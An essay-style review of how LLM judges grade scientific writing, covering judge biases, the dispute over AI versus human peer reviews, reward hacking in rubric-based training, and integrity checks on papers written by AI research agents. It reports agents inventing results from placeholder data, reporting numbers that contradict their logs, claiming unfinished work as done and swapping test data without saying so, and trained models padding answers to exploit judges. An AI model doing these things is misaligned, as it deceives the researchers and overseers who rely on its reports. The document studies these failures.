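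The easiest way to reduce a judge's preference for its own model family is to use a judge from another family, but some studies don't. In the IdeaScientist study, Qwen3.6-27B scored proposals from a system built on the same model. Such a preference would matter little for the system's 14% lead over the best competing research system on that model, because it would help both, but it could have inflated the 5.9% lead over a system running Claude Opus 4.8. Liu, Tao and colleagues say they checked their measures through cross-evaluation and manual annotation.

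### Length, order and wording

Length is hard to separate from quality because a longer text can contain more. In the ICLR tests by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5's reviews averaged 3,447 words and human reviews averaged 454. GPT-5's reviews contained 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, while a single human review contained 27% of those raised by the paper's other reviewers. But a typical GPT-5 review contained 36 points, compared with 11 in a typical human review. When the researchers compared equal numbers of points, most of the difference disappeared.

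Length alone does not guarantee a high score. Fichtl and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade the reviews on a seven-point scale. Llama's ICLR reviews were four times as long as the human ones, but both sets averaged 3.5. For papers in *Nature Communications*, Qwen's reviews were slightly shorter than Llama's (913 words against 992) and scored almost twice as high (5.9 against 3.0). A fair test compares texts of similar length, and a separate score for conciseness shows how much extra words hurt a text. Human reviews beat all three models on only one of GPT-5's five criteria, conciseness.

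Pairwise judges can also favour a text because of its position in the prompt. Li, Qin and Sheng found that Gemini's preference between two articles often changed when they swapped the order. They estimate that it made the wrong choice in 22% to 41% of comparisons, depending on the type of article. They inferred this from inconsistencies in Gemini's choices, because nobody knows the true ranking. In their model, these error rates mean swapping the order would change the winner in about 34% to 48% of pairs. Counting a win only if the same text wins in both orders keeps position from deciding the outcome.

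A judge should also give the same answer to questions that mean the same thing. When Bao and colleagues asked LLM judges to compare two hypotheses directly, the judges matched the scientists on 53% to 61% of pairs, but their preferences changed when the researchers reworded the question in a logically equivalent way. Two human reviewers put a pair of conference papers in the same order 61% of the time, though ranking finished papers is a different task. Evaluators can ask the question in several ways and treat a pair as tied if the answers conflict. *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (Ananya, 2026) and *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) report that automated paper checkers can also be misled.

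### Errors that different models share

Models from different developers can also make the same errors. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude review ICLR 2026 papers. The AI scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. At those figures, averaging the scores of any number of similar models could raise the correlation with human scores to at most 0.15/√0.49, or 0.21. The average of two human reviewers would have a higher correlation with a third, 0.26, if two human reviews of the same paper have a correlation of about 0.2, roughly the level at recent ICLR conferences.

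The 0.15 may be unusually low. When Fichtl and colleagues tested GPT-5 on papers from the same conference, its scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the human average, so the model and the prompt seem to matter a great deal. But the same pattern appears in judgements of peer reviews. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* reports that AI judges agreed closely with each other about which criticisms were significant, with an AC1 of 0.83 to 0.88, but less closely with human experts, with an AC1 of 0.43 to 0.55.

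Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI review scores predicted acceptance for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one human review and at least one review that a detector labelled AI-written. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. Part of that gap is probably because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones.

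A sample of texts with expert scores can reveal an error that a whole panel of models shares.

### Are AI-written peer reviews better than human ones?

The choice of grader can decide a study's result, as in a recent dispute over peer reviews. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared 134 human reviews of 124 papers with reviews of the same papers by Claude Opus 4.8. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts. They set a high standard, since 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated their review's quality as high or very high.

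GPT-5.5, which comes from a different developer than the model that wrote the AI reviews, judged pairs of peer reviews, one by AI and one by a human. It read every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that the AI review won every time. Three former journal editors, who didn't know that AI had written one review in each pair, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements.

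Studies that asked the authors of the papers got mixed answers. The computational biologist Heng Li describes two such surveys in a blog post, *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026). In one, by Lemberger and colleagues, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. The other followed AAAI-26, a large AI conference that gave every paper under full review an AI review as well as the human ones. Its results appear in the table with those of other studies:

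| Graders | What they graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 134 pairs of reviews from rapidPeer | The AI review won every pair |
| GPT-5 | Reviews of 50 ICLR papers | GPT-5's reviews averaged 6.7 out of 7, human reviews 3.5 |
| Three former editors | Ten of the rapidPeer pairs | The AI review won 26 of 30 judgements |
| Two editors at a cardiology journal | Reviews of 40 manuscripts | AI reviews scored higher on five of seven criteria |
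| Authors, in the survey by Lemberger and colleagues | Reviews of their papers | Human reviews scored higher except for clarity and politeness |
| Participants in the AAAI-26 survey | Reviews from the conference | AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria, but made more technical errors and too much of minor issues |

The most one-sided results come from AI judges, but the studies differ in their fields, their models and the quality of their human reviews, so the choice of grader may not explain all of the difference. Two further comparisons are less favourable to AI. King and Worthington acknowledge that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. When expert scientists graded the reviews, GPT-5.2's review matched or beat the top-rated human review on 48.6% of papers, according to the website of CMU Paper Reviewer, an automated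 reviewing tool.

Heng Li has several objections to the Harvard study. He argues that AI models make similar judgments, so GPT-5.5's preference for Claude's reviews is weak evidence of quality. He also argues that the former editors couldn't judge the scientific depth of the comments because they hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would. He adds that no study has tested AI reviews in the normal journal process, where authors must answer every point. Li has seen an AI review with more than 30 points, and considers a long review that misses the central scientific issue worse than a short one. He concedes that authors may prefer whichever review requires less work.

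Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, also relays the criticisms that an LLM produced the criteria for comparing the reviews and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' fields. Erz does credit the study for its many robustness checks.

The best reply to concerns about bias in the AI judge is that King and Worthington tested for several kinds. Turner reports that the AI reviews kept their lead when the comparison included only reviews of similar length, and when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in an AI style. According to Dolan, GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs when it could also read the manuscript. The AI reviews also made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate, which is not a matter of taste. The criticism of the criteria doesn't affect the overall ranking, because GPT-5.5 based that ranking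 on the two reviews alone.

These checks make style and length unlikely explanations. They don't rule out that GPT-5.5 and Claude favour the same kinds of comments, because rewriting a review leaves its points unchanged. Both models might favour a long series of specific corrections when an author mainly needs to know whether the central argument works. The AAAI-26 survey gives some support to this worry, since its respondents ranked weak big-picture judgement, nitpicking and excessive verbosity as the main faults of AI reviews.

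The editors' choices are the best evidence against a purely AI preference, but they cover only ten papers. Li's conclusion that authors and reviewers generally prefer human reviews also goes too far, since AI reviews did better on most criteria in the AAAI-26 survey. King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers, and the authors in their survey rated only the human reviews. A more decisive study would give authors both reviews without saying which was which, and have independent experts judge the revised papers.

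The scores in AI reviews may not be more useful, even if the reviews turn out to be. In tests by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5's reviews raised 46% of the concerns that counted as essential in the human reviews and a smaller share of the minor ones, but its scores for the same papers were 2.5 points too high by human standards.

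## When the score is used to improve the text

A developer can use a content score to change a text as well as to judge it, and the score then becomes a target. One way is to put the score and the grader's comments into the writing model's prompt and ask for a revision, as Ren and Wang did with ChatGPT's proposals. This changes only that text, because the model stays the same. The other way is reinforcement learning, which uses the score as a reward in training. The model writes many texts, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of text more likely. This affects everything the model writes afterwards.

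Revision loops and training both rely on selection. A revision loop often keeps the version with the best score. GRPO, the algorithm used in all the training studies below, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

### Picking the best of ten drafts

A simple model shows why selection raises the score more than the quality:

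score = quality + a feature the grader likes + noise

The feature might be length or a confident tone. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM judge's score the same way.

Suppose the three parts vary independently between drafts and follow normal distributions, with variances of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.5. The standard deviation of the score is then √2.5, or 1.58. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring draft is on average 2.43 points above the mean score. Each part contributes to that lead in proportion to its variance, so quality, with 1.0 of the total variance of 2.5, contributes 40%, or 0.97 points.

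| Best of ten drafts against the average draft | Score | Quality | Liked feature | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality varies as much as the feature | +2.43 | +0.97 | +0.97 | +0.49 |
| Quality hardly varies (variance 0.1) | +1.95 | +0.12 | +1.22 | +0.61 |
| The feature harms quality | +3.61 | −0.66 | +3.94 | +0.33 |

The second row may be more realistic when one model writes all ten drafts. In the third row, the feature is padding, and the grader adds three points for every point of quality lost to padding. Picking the draft with the highest score then makes the text worse.

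Scoring the winner again with the same grader removes only the noise. In the first row, the winner would still appear to be 1.94 points better than average, twice the real gain. A second grader whose scores aren't affected by the feature would give the correct figure of 0.97.

Training can raise the score much further than one round of selection, because each new batch of drafts comes from a model already trained towards the previous highest-scoring drafts. Length is easier to add than quality, so it may account for more and more of the gain. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises this way without an improvement in quality.

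### Revising papers with a reviewer's comments

Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, built a loop in which an AI agent revises a paper and an AI reviewer scores and criticises each version. The agent can rewrite the text, change the code and run new experiments. They ran five rounds on 30 papers submitted to ICLR, 25 of which the conference had rejected. The loop's reviewer gave the originals an average score of 5.37 and the best revisions of each paper an average of 6.53, a gain of 1.16 points. Stanford Reviewer, an outside AI system whose scores the agent never saw, gave them 5.50 and 6.15, a gain of 0.65.

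A little over half the gain therefore also appeared in another grader's scores. Both figures may be too high, because they compare each original with the best of five revisions. If a reviewer's scores for an unchanged paper had a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of five revisions would score 0.58 higher than the original on average, even if none of them improved the paper. But Stanford Reviewer also gave higher scores to later versions, which noise alone would not explain.

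Vats and colleagues also ran the agent without the reviewer's comments, giving it the same self-review prompt each round instead, and its papers improved much less. This comparison is weaker evidence because only the reviewer used in the loop scored these papers, and only the guided agent had a chance to learn what that reviewer scored highly.

The guided agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing experiments or unclear writing, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself. This is partly because its instructions told it to leave each paper's central contribution alone. *HLER* (2026) describes a similar loop for economics papers. Over 12 runs, its reviewer's average score rose from 4.8 to 6.3 out of 10, with clarity up by 2.1 points and novelty by only 0.3. The small change in novelty is mildly reassuring, because a reviewer that mistook polish for other qualities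 would have raised that score more.

The best evidence that such loops improve a text comes from human readers. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an LLM search for a rubric whose scores predict how often other researchers will cite a paper. An LLM then rewrote papers to score higher on that rubric, changing the wording but not the tables of results. For each of 364 papers, three readers who had or were working towards a relevant PhD compared the revision with the original, without knowing which was which. The majority preferred the revision for 287 papers (79%), and readers chose the revision in 74% of individual judgements.

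These choices show that the rewriting helped, but not that the rubric contributed to the improvement. Borderline papers gained 3.33 points when the rewriter had the rubric and 1.24 when it didn't, but Zhao and colleagues measured both gains with the same rubric, which should favor a rewriter that has read it. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. In addition, they cannot guarantee that the rewriting left every technical claim intact.

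### Training a model to write research plans

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) used scores as a training reward. LLMs extracted a research goal and a rubric of ten requirements for a good plan from each of several thousand papers. Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, wrote plans for these goals, and a frozen copy of it graded them. Only the grader saw the rubric, which made grading easier than writing. A requirement counted as met only if that part of the plan also broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and cost-efficient. The reward was the share of requirements met, minus a full point if the plan ran over 750 words. Goel and colleagues added the limit because plans had grown much longer in early runs.

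Twenty-five experts then compared plans from the trained and the original model for 100 machine-learning goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and the average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. But the trained model did not win on everything:

| Which plan is better at this? | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
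| Leading to better research outcomes | 73.4% |
| Investigating the question soundly | 72.5% |
| Making clear what to do | 43.7% |
| Being feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

Claude 4 Sonnet, which played no part in the reward, also graded the plans during training, and its grades revealed the last of these problems. The model's own grades for cost-efficiency rose while Claude's fell. After about 120 training steps, the overall scores also diverged, and later plans contained more superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues used the version of the model from step 100.

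The experts' choices also provide a test of LLM judges. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of experts on 75.3% of pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on 73.9%, but its kappa was only 0.27, because both it and the experts usually preferred the trained model. Claude, which helped decide when to stop training, agreed on 50.0%, with a kappa of 0.08, so it was no better than a coin toss at predicting which plan experts would prefer overall. On feasibility alone it agreed with them 73% of the time, which may be why it detected the loss of efficiency.

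All three LLM judges were stricter than the experts about whether a plan met a requirement. They agreed with 89–98% of the experts' findings that a requirement was unmet, but with only 22–49% of the findings that one was met, probably because the experts accepted partial solutions. The experts found that the trained model's plans met 79.8% of the requirements and the original model's met 73.8%. An LLM judge would put both figures far lower, so they are hard to interpret without knowing who graded the plans.

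Goel and colleagues had no experts for other fields. LLM judges found that a model trained on medical papers also did 15% better than the original on machine-learning goals, which suggests it had learned some general planning skills. But when the judges chose between two plans without a rubric, they disagreed about whether training in other fields had helped. For medical papers and recent preprints, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini preferred the trained model's plan in 56–69% of pairs, while Claude preferred it in only about 29%.

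### Learning the rubric from readers' choices

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write rubrics that agree with readers, because a reward is only as good as its rubric. They collected 5,651 pairs of research reports, with both reports in a pair answering the same question. For each pair, three of their 16 experts chose the better report. The model gained a point when its rubric scored the experts' choice higher and lost a point otherwise. Smaller parts of its reward depended on correct formatting and on an LLM's assessment of the rubric.

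The learned rubrics matched the experts' choice on 65.7% of new pairs, compared with 60.8% for rubrics that GPT-5 wrote from a prompt. A single general rubric for all questions matched it on 48.8%, slightly worse than guessing. The pairs were hard because the researchers had already filtered out obviously weak reports.

Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs of reports, which Lv and colleagues treat as a practical upper limit for the rubrics. That is correct if the experts disagreed only because in some pairs neither report was better. If every pair had a better report and each expert had the same chance of choosing the wrong one, a perfect rubric would match the majority on about 92% of pairs. The learned rubrics may therefore have more room to improve than Lv and colleagues suggest.

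Lv and colleagues then used the rubrics as rewards for a model that writes research reports. Its score from LLM judges on a public benchmark rose from 41.8 to 49.3, compared with 43.4 when GPT-5 wrote the rubrics. Human preferences shaped the reward, but people did not compare the trained model's reports with those it wrote before training.

Developers can also train the grader, which can exploit its reward just as a writer can. *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* trained models to grade related-work sections and peer reviews. A model received 1.5 points for the correct score and 0.5 for a wrong score within the scale. In early runs, some models exploited this by producing responses that dealt only with the scoring criteria, and some kept writing until they hit the length limit. The researchers added a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from an acceptable length,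 reaching a full point at the maximum length. The finished models graded peer reviews more accurately than the baseline models and also did better on types of grading task that were not in their training.

### Higher scores, worse answers

Training a model on a reward for long enough can make its answers worse. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model on science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a cheap judge, and tested it every 20 steps on scholarly questions from another dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded the same answers. Both judges' scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at about 67% and then fell by 22 points while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising. A constant difference in strictness cannot explain this divergence. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. Hiding a random half of the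 criteria at each step made each criterion a less reliable target and reduced the fall to 16 points.

A better judge solves only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a judge that credits criteria the answer doesn't meet from a rubric that leaves out something important. The researchers measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that three stronger judges all rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more accurate judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

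Yet the model trained with the better judge gave worse answers. The three stronger judges preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, and only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out.

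*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training a small model on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on physicians' criteria not used in training from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum, which lets a model make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting easy ones. The researchers then grouped the criteria so that a group counted only if all its criteria were met, and gave each group a condition that would void it. The score on the physicians' criteria recovered to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

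Ordinary rubric training worked much better on writing tasks. Two LLM judges with no rubric almost never preferred the untrained model's writing. On science questions, one of these judges preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%, so a study with only one of them would have reported either a clear success or a clear failure, depending on the judge.

Exploitation can also start late, so a short training run can look safe only because the model hasn't yet learned to exploit the judge. Wang and colleagues set up a judge to give a bonus to any answer with a certain feature. In tests on following instructions, the model began to exploit a bonus for particular words at about step 116 and one for self-praise at about step 478. It tended to start sooner if good answers already contained the feature. In two of eight settings, it never learned to exploit the bonus.

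### Checks outside the loop

Several kinds of check can help separate better writing from a better fit to the grader:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A different LLM judge with the same rubric | Preferences peculiar to the training judge | Preferences the judges share, and faults the rubric leaves out |
| An LLM judge with no rubric | Faults the rubric leaves out | Preferences the judges share |
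| Blind experts | Preferences that LLM judges share | Errors that take longer to find than the experts have |
| New topics | Gains that depend on the training topics | Habits that please the grader on any topic |
| A measure the writer never saw, such as a reference check | Damage to whatever it measures | Damage to anything else |

Testing on new topics is a weak check if the grader stays the same. In the study by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising on questions outside the training data, because headings and lists can be used in answers to any question. Using a different grader is a stronger check, though the new grader may share some of the first one's biases.

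Blind evaluation by experts is the most convincing check when the aim is a text that people prefer. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) similarly used human ratings as an independent check on a loop in which one LLM edited essays and another scored them. But expert evaluation is time-consuming; the expert study of research plans took 225 hours and covered only one comparison in one field.

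An outside check becomes less independent once developers use it to make choices. Goel and colleagues picked the version of their model that scored best with Claude, so Claude's scores for that version are probably a little too high, for the same reason that the top score among ten drafts tends to be too high. They ran the expert comparison only once, after making all their choices, so selection could not inflate its result.

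## Checking the paper against the research behind it

Blind experts can judge which of two papers is clearer or better argued, but the text rarely tells them whether the experiments took place. Suppose two papers both report that a method reached 84.2% accuracy, averaged over ten runs. One team ran the method ten times. The other ran it once, or typed in a plausible number. The sentences are identical, so a grader who reads only the text has to treat them alike. An *integrity check* compares what a paper reports with the material the research left behind:

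| Material | What a grader can check with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Whether the program does what the paper describes, and whether someone typed results into it | Whether anyone ran this version |
| Logs | Which experiments ran, how often and with which settings | Whether they were the right experiments |
| Raw results | Where each number in the paper comes from | Whether the experiment behind it was sound |
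| A dated plan | Whether the method or the goal changed after the results came in | Whether the plan was any good |

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much logs and code help in finding faults in AI-generated research. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the output of two AI research systems for four faults: poorly chosen benchmarks, test data leaking into training, misused metrics, and reporting only the runs that did best on the test data. For each fault, they used 200 cases, half of which had it. Gemini was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

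Part of that gain comes from how Luo and colleagues built the test. They had few or no natural examples of two of the faults, so they inserted some. To create data leakage, they altered the code and logs. They don't mention altering the paper, so it may have contained no clue to the leakage. The gain was largest for leakage, from 46% to 80%, and smaller for selective reporting, from 54% to 70%. Even with all the material, Gemini wrongly flagged 30% of the cases without a fault, so a person would still have to check its findings.

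The same study shows that reading a paper may not reveal how the research was done. In one experiment, the researchers deliberately mislabeled 20% of the test data they gave the systems, so no method should have scored much above 80%. The AI Scientist v2 twice reported 100% accuracy. The researchers found in its code that it had replaced the data with a subset or with examples of its own, and its papers did not always disclose this.

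Other groups have built similar audits. *ScientistOne* (2026) re-runs the submitted code to check whether it reproduces the reported score, and has an LLM compare the method section with the code. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a search for results typed directly into scripts and for synthetic data used in place of the dataset a paper names. *FARS* asked its reviewers to check each paper against its code, logs and raw output. Such checks need material that many developers don't release. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, 83% of the systems disclose code but only 38% disclose random seeds and run traces. Even when code is available and runs, it may not produce the numbers in the paper.

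### Made-up results and untested ideas

Much of the early concern about invented results comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which gave AI agents research tasks taken from machine-learning workshops. Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out the experiments for ten tasks, and in eight it reported results from synthetic or placeholder data. In one case, the logs show that the code failed to run, so the agent generated results instead. Agents did this even when their instructions forbade it. Later papers often cite the finding as "80%", but it is based on only ten tasks and one model that is now old.

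The finished papers averaged 7.4 to 7.8 out of 10 for clarity but only 3.4 to 4.1 for soundness. The two LLM judges could see the code, while human reviewers mainly read the papers. The human reviewers caught some invented results because the numbers were implausible, such as a score of 0.65 for random sampling that should have been near 0.5. They would have missed invented results with plausible numbers. The LLM judges still disagreed after seeing the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the papers 2.0 to 2.8 for soundness, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had run the experiments, gave them 4.7 to 5.6.

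With a research proposal, the only way to find out whether its promise was real is to carry it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to do this. Each got a randomly assigned idea, written either by a human expert or by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and spent 103 hours on it on average. Other experts then scored the resulting papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from. Reviewers in an earlier study had already scored the same ideas on paper, also from 1 to 10:

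| | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

After execution, scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas then scored higher, but with only 43 projects the difference was not significant. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their early lead, not that the human ideas were better. Scores before and after execution were mostly weakly correlated, so reviewers' early scores were a poor guide to how a project would turn out, whether a human or an AI had proposed it.

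### Nine agents and fifteen open problems

*Into the Unknown*, from October 2026, checks the integrity and scientific content of AI-written papers. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, helped choose 15 of their own papers in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. For each paper, they proposed a follow-up that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. One task is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its output fails.

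The scientists also stated what a successful follow-up would have to establish. Claude Opus 5 drafted task descriptions and rubrics from their answers, and the scientists made 112 edits. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and every condition the grader would apply. The agents had internet access and no time limit, and the researchers restarted them up to five times so they could review their own work.

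A submission had to meet three conditions. *Integrity* means the paper's claims and numbers match the code and logs. *Completeness* means the agent delivered everything the task required, including records such as a plan dated before the experiments. *Sufficiency* means the work meets the scientist's conditions for success. GPT-6-Astra, run as an agent that could inspect all the files, graded each submission four times. An item passed only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

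None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity. The table counts papers out of 15 per agent:

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Papers passing at least 90% of them | Papers passing all of them | Items on the set direction passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 97.77% | 13 | 11 | 83.62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.38% | 9 | 4 | 80.00% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88.73% | 9 | 6 | 74.89% |
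| Claude Fable 5 | 66.50% | 0 | 0 | 71.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.26% | 0 | 0 | 60.15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.65% | 0 | 0 | 51.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.50% | 0 | 0 | 66.83% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.36% | 0 | 0 | 52.86% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.41% | 0 | 0 | 44.25% |

GPT-6-Astra also wrote the only complete submission, which passed on integrity but did not meet the scientist's conditions. These results will soon be out of date. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 90% of the integrity items, compared with 60% for Claude Opus 5, and both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out after the test.

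The most common integrity fault was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the judge found in 90 submissions. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 contained false claims that some work had been completed. Only two contained results that were typed into the code but presented as if the program had computed them.

To find out how these faults arose, the researchers read the records of 64 runs. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted its own work too readily. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four types of mathematical kernel at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but based it on the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

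### Nearly every item, or all of them

GPT-6-Astra passed 97.77% of its integrity items, but only 73.33% of its papers passed them all. Most of this drop comes from requiring a paper to pass every item. With about 18 integrity items per paper, each with an independent 97.77% chance of passing, about 67% of papers would pass them all. For an agent that passes 65% of items, the chance would be about one in 2,000 per paper. The item percentages therefore show real differences between the weaker agents that the zeros in the table hide.

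The choice of rule also changes how the agents rank. Claude Opus 5.5 passed slightly more items than GPT-5.6-Sol, but GPT-5.6-Sol had more papers with no failures, because its failures were in fewer papers.

A strict rule is appropriate for integrity, but it treats minor and serious problems alike. One paper claimed ten repetitions when the logs recorded nine, and the strict rule would fail it just as it would fail a paper reporting an experiment that was never run.

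### Invented numbers or misplaced ones?

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, re-examined the benchmark's published files to find out where the unsupported numbers came from. Annotators checked results from 18 submissions against the agents' own files and found 53 numbers without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six had no source. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly attach real numbers to the wrong results and rarely report numbers with no source.

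Their own data make this conclusion less certain. They slightly changed the last digits of numbers from the papers, so that the new values were certainly wrong. About 87% of these false values also appeared somewhere in the files, which contain a huge number of values. For the unsupported numbers, the share was 89%, so an agent that had invented all of them could have produced much the same result. However, the altered values were close to real ones, and invented numbers further from the real ones would match less often. Some cases do look like mix-ups, such as a baseline's result credited to the new method. In another case, though, the only match for a reported overhead factor of 1.57 was a line saying that a step took 1.57 seconds.

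Finding a number in the files is therefore not enough to show that it is correct. The automatic checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built works in three steps:

1. It finds every place in the result files where the number occurs.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the file. If the paper reports an entropy of 0.8749 bits, an entry of 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" is a good match.
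3. It repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered numbers, and certifies the original only if it matches better than all of them.

Annotators confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified. However, the checker certified only about a quarter of all results, and most of the others were also traceable, so an uncertified number is not necessarily wrong.

Across the benchmark, the checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 14% in Claude Opus 5.5's. The official judge had still rated Claude Opus 5.5 almost as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol, possibly because the official rubrics have on average only 2.4 items per paper on where numbers come from. A paper can pass those items if its main numbers are right, even if its other numbers are hard to trace.

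### A second judge

GPT-6-Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent, so its grades may have been biased towards its own work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. Claude also found the fewest integrity faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, failing 1.3% of their items compared with 8.1% for Anthropic's. Such bias is therefore unlikely to explain OpenAI's lead.

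The number of papers that pass is much less certain. Claude passed 12 of the 30 papers on integrity, and GPT-6-Astra passed six. They gave the same verdict on 22 (Cohen's kappa of about 0.39). Nobody has had experts settle the disagreements, so it is unclear which judge is more accurate.

*Into the Unknown* compared the same two models for consistency by having each grade 52 submissions four times. GPT-6-Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of submissions, and Claude for 69.2%. But Claude was more consistent on individual integrity items, at 92.7% against 87.6% for GPT-6-Astra. A paper with five faults still fails if the judge drops one of them on a later grading, while a paper with only one fault then passes. Claude was the more lenient judge, so its verdicts may have been less stable because more of them depended on a single fault. The researchers chose GPT-6-Astra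 as their judge because of its consistency.

### Necessary conditions and merit

To test the rubrics, the researchers gave scientists three anonymised follow-ups to their own papers, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. They split the scientists' answers into separate criticisms. They then checked whether any rubric item covered each criticism and, if so, whether the judge had reached the same verdict as the scientist. The percentages are averages over papers:

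| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Same verdict, if covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper meet the set direction? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What major weaknesses would you raise as a reviewer? | 133 | 96.97% | 80.34% |
| Is it near the scientific standard of your original paper? | 73 | 89.05% | 68.68% |

The rubrics did best on the question they were designed for. On scientific quality and impact, averaging over papers makes the rubrics look better than they were, because they missed the most on the papers with the most criticisms. Counting all 73 criticisms equally, the rubrics covered 55, and the judge agreed with the scientist on 35, or just under half.

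The missed criticisms often concerned the quality of an argument. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this, and the judge passed both with high confidence because the paper compared its method with several others. The scientist accepted that the paper made these comparisons, but they didn't explain why the method took the form it did.

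*Into the Unknown* concludes that rubrics can reliably check necessary conditions, but that scientific merit still needs expert review. A necessary condition is one that a good paper has to meet, such as reporting numbers that match the logs. A paper can meet all of these conditions and still be dull, badly argued or unimportant. Even the condition called "sufficiency" doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the requirements that a scientist thought to write down in advance.

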